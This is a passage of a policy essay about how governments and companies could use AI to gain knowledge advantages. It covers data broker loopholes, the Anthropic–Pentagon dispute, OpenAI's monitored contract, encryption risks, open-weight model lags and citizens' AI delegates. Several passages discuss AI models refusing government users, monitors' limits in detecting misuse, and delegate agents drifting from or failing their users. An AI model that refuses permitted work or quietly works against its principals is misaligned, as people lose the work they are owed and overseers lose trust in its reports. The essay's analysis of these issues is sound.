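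If the risk is low mainly because AI capabilities are limited, that is reassuring only while the limits last. AI that speeds up AI research could remove them sooner, and Bostrom thought this was the most likely way for one system to gain a decisive lead. METR saw extensive private data before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the July models, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

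## What could stop one holder from knowing far more than everyone else

AI models may not yet be capable enough to take control for themselves, but a government or company can already use them to learn far more about people than people know about it. Laws, contracts and encryption can limit what that holder learns. Rival models and citizens' own AI can help everyone else catch up.

### What American agencies can buy

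The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home or read someone's email. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally also need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. But that case was about records the government demands, and agencies have argued that they can buy similar records from a data broker without a warrant, as any advertiser could.

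The Stored Communications Act of 1986 leaves a similar gap. It stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but not from passing them to a private buyer, who can sell them to an agency. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate didn't pass it.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists records of people's movements, web browsing and associations among those the government can buy this way. American law mostly regulates how an agency gets a record, and does much less to limit what the agency may work out by combining that record with others.

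Germany has gone further. In February 2023 its Federal Constitutional Court struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyse their data automatically, which Hesse did with Palantir's software. The court held that combining lawfully obtained records can still intrude on people's privacy, because it can produce new knowledge about them. The police therefore need stronger grounds for more intrusive analysis. But the court didn't forbid such analysis altogether, and Hesse rewrote its law and kept the software.

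European law is weaker on national security. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European AI company that refused such work would therefore have to rely on its contract.

### Anthropic's refusal

Contracts became the main limit in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the department's work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses"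 instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The Pentagon and Amodei disagreed about whether the law already forbade mass surveillance of Americans. A Pentagon spokesman called it illegal and said the department had no interest in using AI for it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei replied that some of it was legal because the law had not caught up with AI. Both could be right if the spokesman didn't count analyzing purchased records as surveillance.

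On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either name it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei pointed out that the threats implied Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation.

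The Pentagon relied on two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

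The courts also stressed different facts. The California court found that once Claude was running in a national security system, Anthropic had no access to it, no technical way to enforce its terms and no direct view of how the department used it. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both findings can be true, because a company that can't interfere with a running model can still train the next one to refuse. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at sabotage by hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

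On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude.

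The refusal hurt Anthropic but didn't deprive the Pentagon of AI. Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If five companies could each do the work, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, there would still be a 67% chance that at least one agreed. Seeing what happened to Anthropic may also make the others less likely to refuse.

Some people think a company should not have this power. In America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a supplier can turn down the government's business, but can't expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, officials who answer to the public should make those decisions. The argument is strong when the public can find out what officials are doing, but voters can't judge a classified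 surveillance programme they have never heard of.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", with some limits, and relies more on technical control. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI might therefore notice a breach itself, whereas Anthropic would have depended on someone telling it.

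The first version of the contract restricted monitoring of Americans' "private information", which didn't rule out using data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly weaken the ban. For example, an agency might collect a large data set for another purpose and find that it included data on millions of Americans.

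*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal view from inside OpenAI, argues that the safeguards matter more than the wording. The safeguards don't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance takes many requests. A monitor that noticed only one improper request in 1,000 would still flag about 1,000 of them in a programme that made a million.

This works only if each request looks improper. The same post describes a hypothetical government that replaces its tax inspectors with AI and orders audits of its political enemies. A model that receives one taxpayer's file can't determine whether someone picked it at random or to target an enemy. To detect the abuse, a monitor would have to compare thousands of requests and need some information about the taxpayers' politics. The Pentagon contract also doesn't apply to domestic agencies such as the FBI or ICE.

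In June, Trump made it harder for suppliers to impose limits. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that wanted to tighten its safeguards might therefore need permission from the agency it was monitoring. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that doesn't stop agencies from analysing data they can lawfully buy.

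In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that it remains unclear whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what counts as unlawful surveillance. He thinks Congress should. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes in the same piece that holding officials accountable works only if those who enforce the rules respect checks on their own power.

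### Amodei's proposals for new law

In June 2026 Amodei proposed closing the data broker loophole, so that agencies could no longer buy the data Americans share with private companies and analyse it in bulk. This would remove a cheap source of information about people who aren't suspected of anything. But agencies would still have their own records, and systems such as SAVE and ELITE show how much they can do by combining those records. The companies would also keep their data and could analyse it themselves.

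Amodei also proposed that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI at least as capable as any the government may use in that action. Suppose a tax authority's AI searches ten years of a firm's accounts and finds 400 suspicious payments. The firm's accountant might have time to explain 20 of them before the hearing, but an equally capable AI could go through them all. But it would also need the evidence. If the authority compared the firm with 5,000 others whose accounts are confidential, the firm's AI could not check the comparison.

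This right would also begin only when the government acted openly. A woman whom an agency is secretly watching has no case against her to dispute, and may not know she is being watched. The proposal would therefore help people dispute how the government uses its knowledge, but would do little to limit how much it knows.

### What encryption still hides

Encryption can protect people even when the law doesn't. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the company that carries it can't analyse the contents or hand them over in readable form. In 2016 an American grand jury demanded a user's records from the messaging service Signal. Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected, because it had kept nothing else.

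Most services reveal more than that. Even if a company can't read the messages, it may know who writes to whom and when, which is often enough to map a group of friends or a political movement. Encryption also doesn't protect a message once it is on the recipient's screen, where spyware or an AI assistant can read it. Suppose a man regularly writes to 20 people, and each has a 30% chance of letting an assistant read their messages. The chance that none of them does is less than 0.1%. On average, the companies that run the assistants could read six of his 20 conversations, even if he had never used an assistant himself.

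Encryption also depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to break it. Much of today's encryption relies on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so governments and companies are moving to new methods. Many of these are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal Claude model (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, December 2026). One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

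The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises continuing the move to post-quantum methods. NIST, the US standards agency, said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (3 December) that it remained confident in its standards.

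The encryption people use now may have a more urgent problem. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that, according to Britain's cybersecurity agency, there are unpublished discoveries about cryptography in current use, separate from Anthropic's papers. It also reported that those discoveries led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". So encryption still hides most of what it hid before, but how long it will do so is less certain.

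This matters even for old messages, because someone can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a method exists. If messages must stay secret for *x* years, the switch to safe encryption takes *y* years, and the old kind fails after *z* years, some messages will come out too early whenever

x + y > z

Suppose each message a dissident sends could put her in danger for the next 10 years, her messaging service takes 5 years to switch to new encryption, and the old encryption fails after 12 years. Everything she sends in the third, fourth and fifth years will become readable while it could still put her in danger.

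A weakness in an encryption method is most valuable to a holder who finds it first and keeps it secret. Once the weakness is public, people can change their encryption, but until then they go on trusting it, as the Germans trusted Enigma. An AI that is good at cryptography could therefore quickly give its owner far more knowledge than everyone else has. It could also help close such a gap if its owner published the flaws it found in time for people to switch.

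### Rivals with similar models

A holder's advantage is smaller if others have AI that is nearly as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He put the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

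People who download a model can keep using it whatever its developer or a government later decides, but users of closed models can lose access. Constantin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and Indian developers lost them overnight.

But the real gap is longer than three months, because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. If a laboratory uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, and a downloadable model matches it three months after that, the public is nine months behind. The delay could matter a great deal for finding a flaw in encryption, though it may hardly matter for reading emails or joining files, which older models already do well.

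People with equally capable models can still have unequal knowledge. Suppose the employer and the union in the strike example both run Kimi. The employer's copy can read the payroll, the door records and every message on the company's computers, so it may be able to tell which workers can't afford to lose a week's pay. The union's copy can read what its members choose to share. The employer may also have the money to run 10,000 copies, while the union can afford ten.

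Downloadable models also weaken the protection contracts give. If no AI company would supply a police force, the force could run a downloadable model on its own computers, with no terms to break and nobody monitoring its requests.

### A balance of AI power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that defences against a government with powerful AI, such as better cybersecurity or ways of making people resistant to propaganda, would work only if the defenders had AI of comparable power. In his view, every countermeasure therefore depends on a balance of AI power. He worries that this balance may not last, because each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader could get further ahead.

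How much a lead is worth depends on the speed of progress. If an AI's capability could be measured by a single number that doubled every *D* months, a leader who was *L* months ahead would be ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With a three-month lead, the leader is only 19% more capable than its rivals if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. So if progress speeds up, rivals could stay three months behind and still find the gap harder to cope with.

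Encryption is a partial exception to Amodei's argument. A cheap phone can encrypt a message that a whole data centre can't decrypt, as long as the mathematics is sound and nobody gets into the phone. German judges also didn't need a better computer than the police to restrict what the police could do. The argument is stronger for hacking and propaganda, where each side must keep adapting to the other.

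A balance between states also does little to protect the people inside them, because each power could still subdue its own population, as Amodei fears. A rival state might expose a ruler's secrets to embarrass him, but it would reveal only what served its own purposes.

In his June essay, Amodei suggests a coalition of democracies that would share AI chips and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. This would give governments a reason to restrain themselves at home. But the other members could hardly expel the United States if it broke the rules, since they would depend on its chips and models. The coalition would also deliberately widen the gap between its members and everyone else, which is safe only if the members keep their promises.

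### AI that works for citizens

The gap could also shrink if citizens used AI to watch the government. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall compares AI to the printing press. Printing made information easier to get, and AI can also find, analyse and explain it. He cites research by Snyder and Strömberg on American newspapers, which found that where newspapers covered politicians more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder.

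Hall imagines everyone having an AI delegate that follows council and school board meetings, tracks what their representatives do between elections and suggests how to vote. Few people have time to do this themselves, so officials can often do as they like unnoticed. The delegate could also claim benefits that people never got around to applying for.

Suppose a city signs 1,000 contracts a year, ten of them corrupt, and a local newspaper can investigate 60. If it picks them at random, it will probably find one corrupt contract or none. If an AI flagged eight of the ten corrupt contracts and 5% of the honest ones, the reporters would have a list of about 58, and they could check them all and find the eight. False alarms do much less harm here than on a list of suspected dissidents, because checking an honest contract does no damage. Officials would learn to make corrupt contracts look ordinary,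 but that takes effort and sometimes fails.

But the city would have to publish its contracts. A citizen's AI can't read a classified file or a minister's private messages, while the government's AI may be able to read the citizen's messages. Laws that open public records are therefore as important to this plan as good models. For the same reason, Bentham wanted the public to be able to walk in and judge the keeper.

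The models also have to give sound advice. Hall reports that AI models in Japan recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers. In another experiment, an AI gave much the same advice on shareholder votes as professional advisers, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse its advice. A politician who knew which model most voters used could write a manifesto to suit it. Hall also found that agents can drift from their original views as they work, which is a serious fault in an agent meant to represent a person for years.

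He thinks researchers can fix much of this with better tests, access to good news sources and trials in places where mistakes do little harm. Ownership is a harder problem, because AI companies control the models that citizens' delegates run on and can change them at any time. If a woman asks her delegate to file a complaint against the company that built it, she can't be sure that it will do its best. Hall wants companies to owe users something like a trustee's duty, with technical ways to detect a breach.

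The companies' published principles don't yet provide that, since each company writes, interprets and enforces its own and can change them at any time. Hall suggests that one company could agree to let outsiders halt its work if its competitors did the same, as countries do in arms control. A delegate running on a downloadable model would depend less on the companies, because none of them could alter it remotely, but its user would have to keep it secure and up to date.

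Even a faithful delegate can only tell people what it finds. In the city example, finding the eight corrupt contracts helps only if a prosecutor will take the case or voters can remove the mayor.
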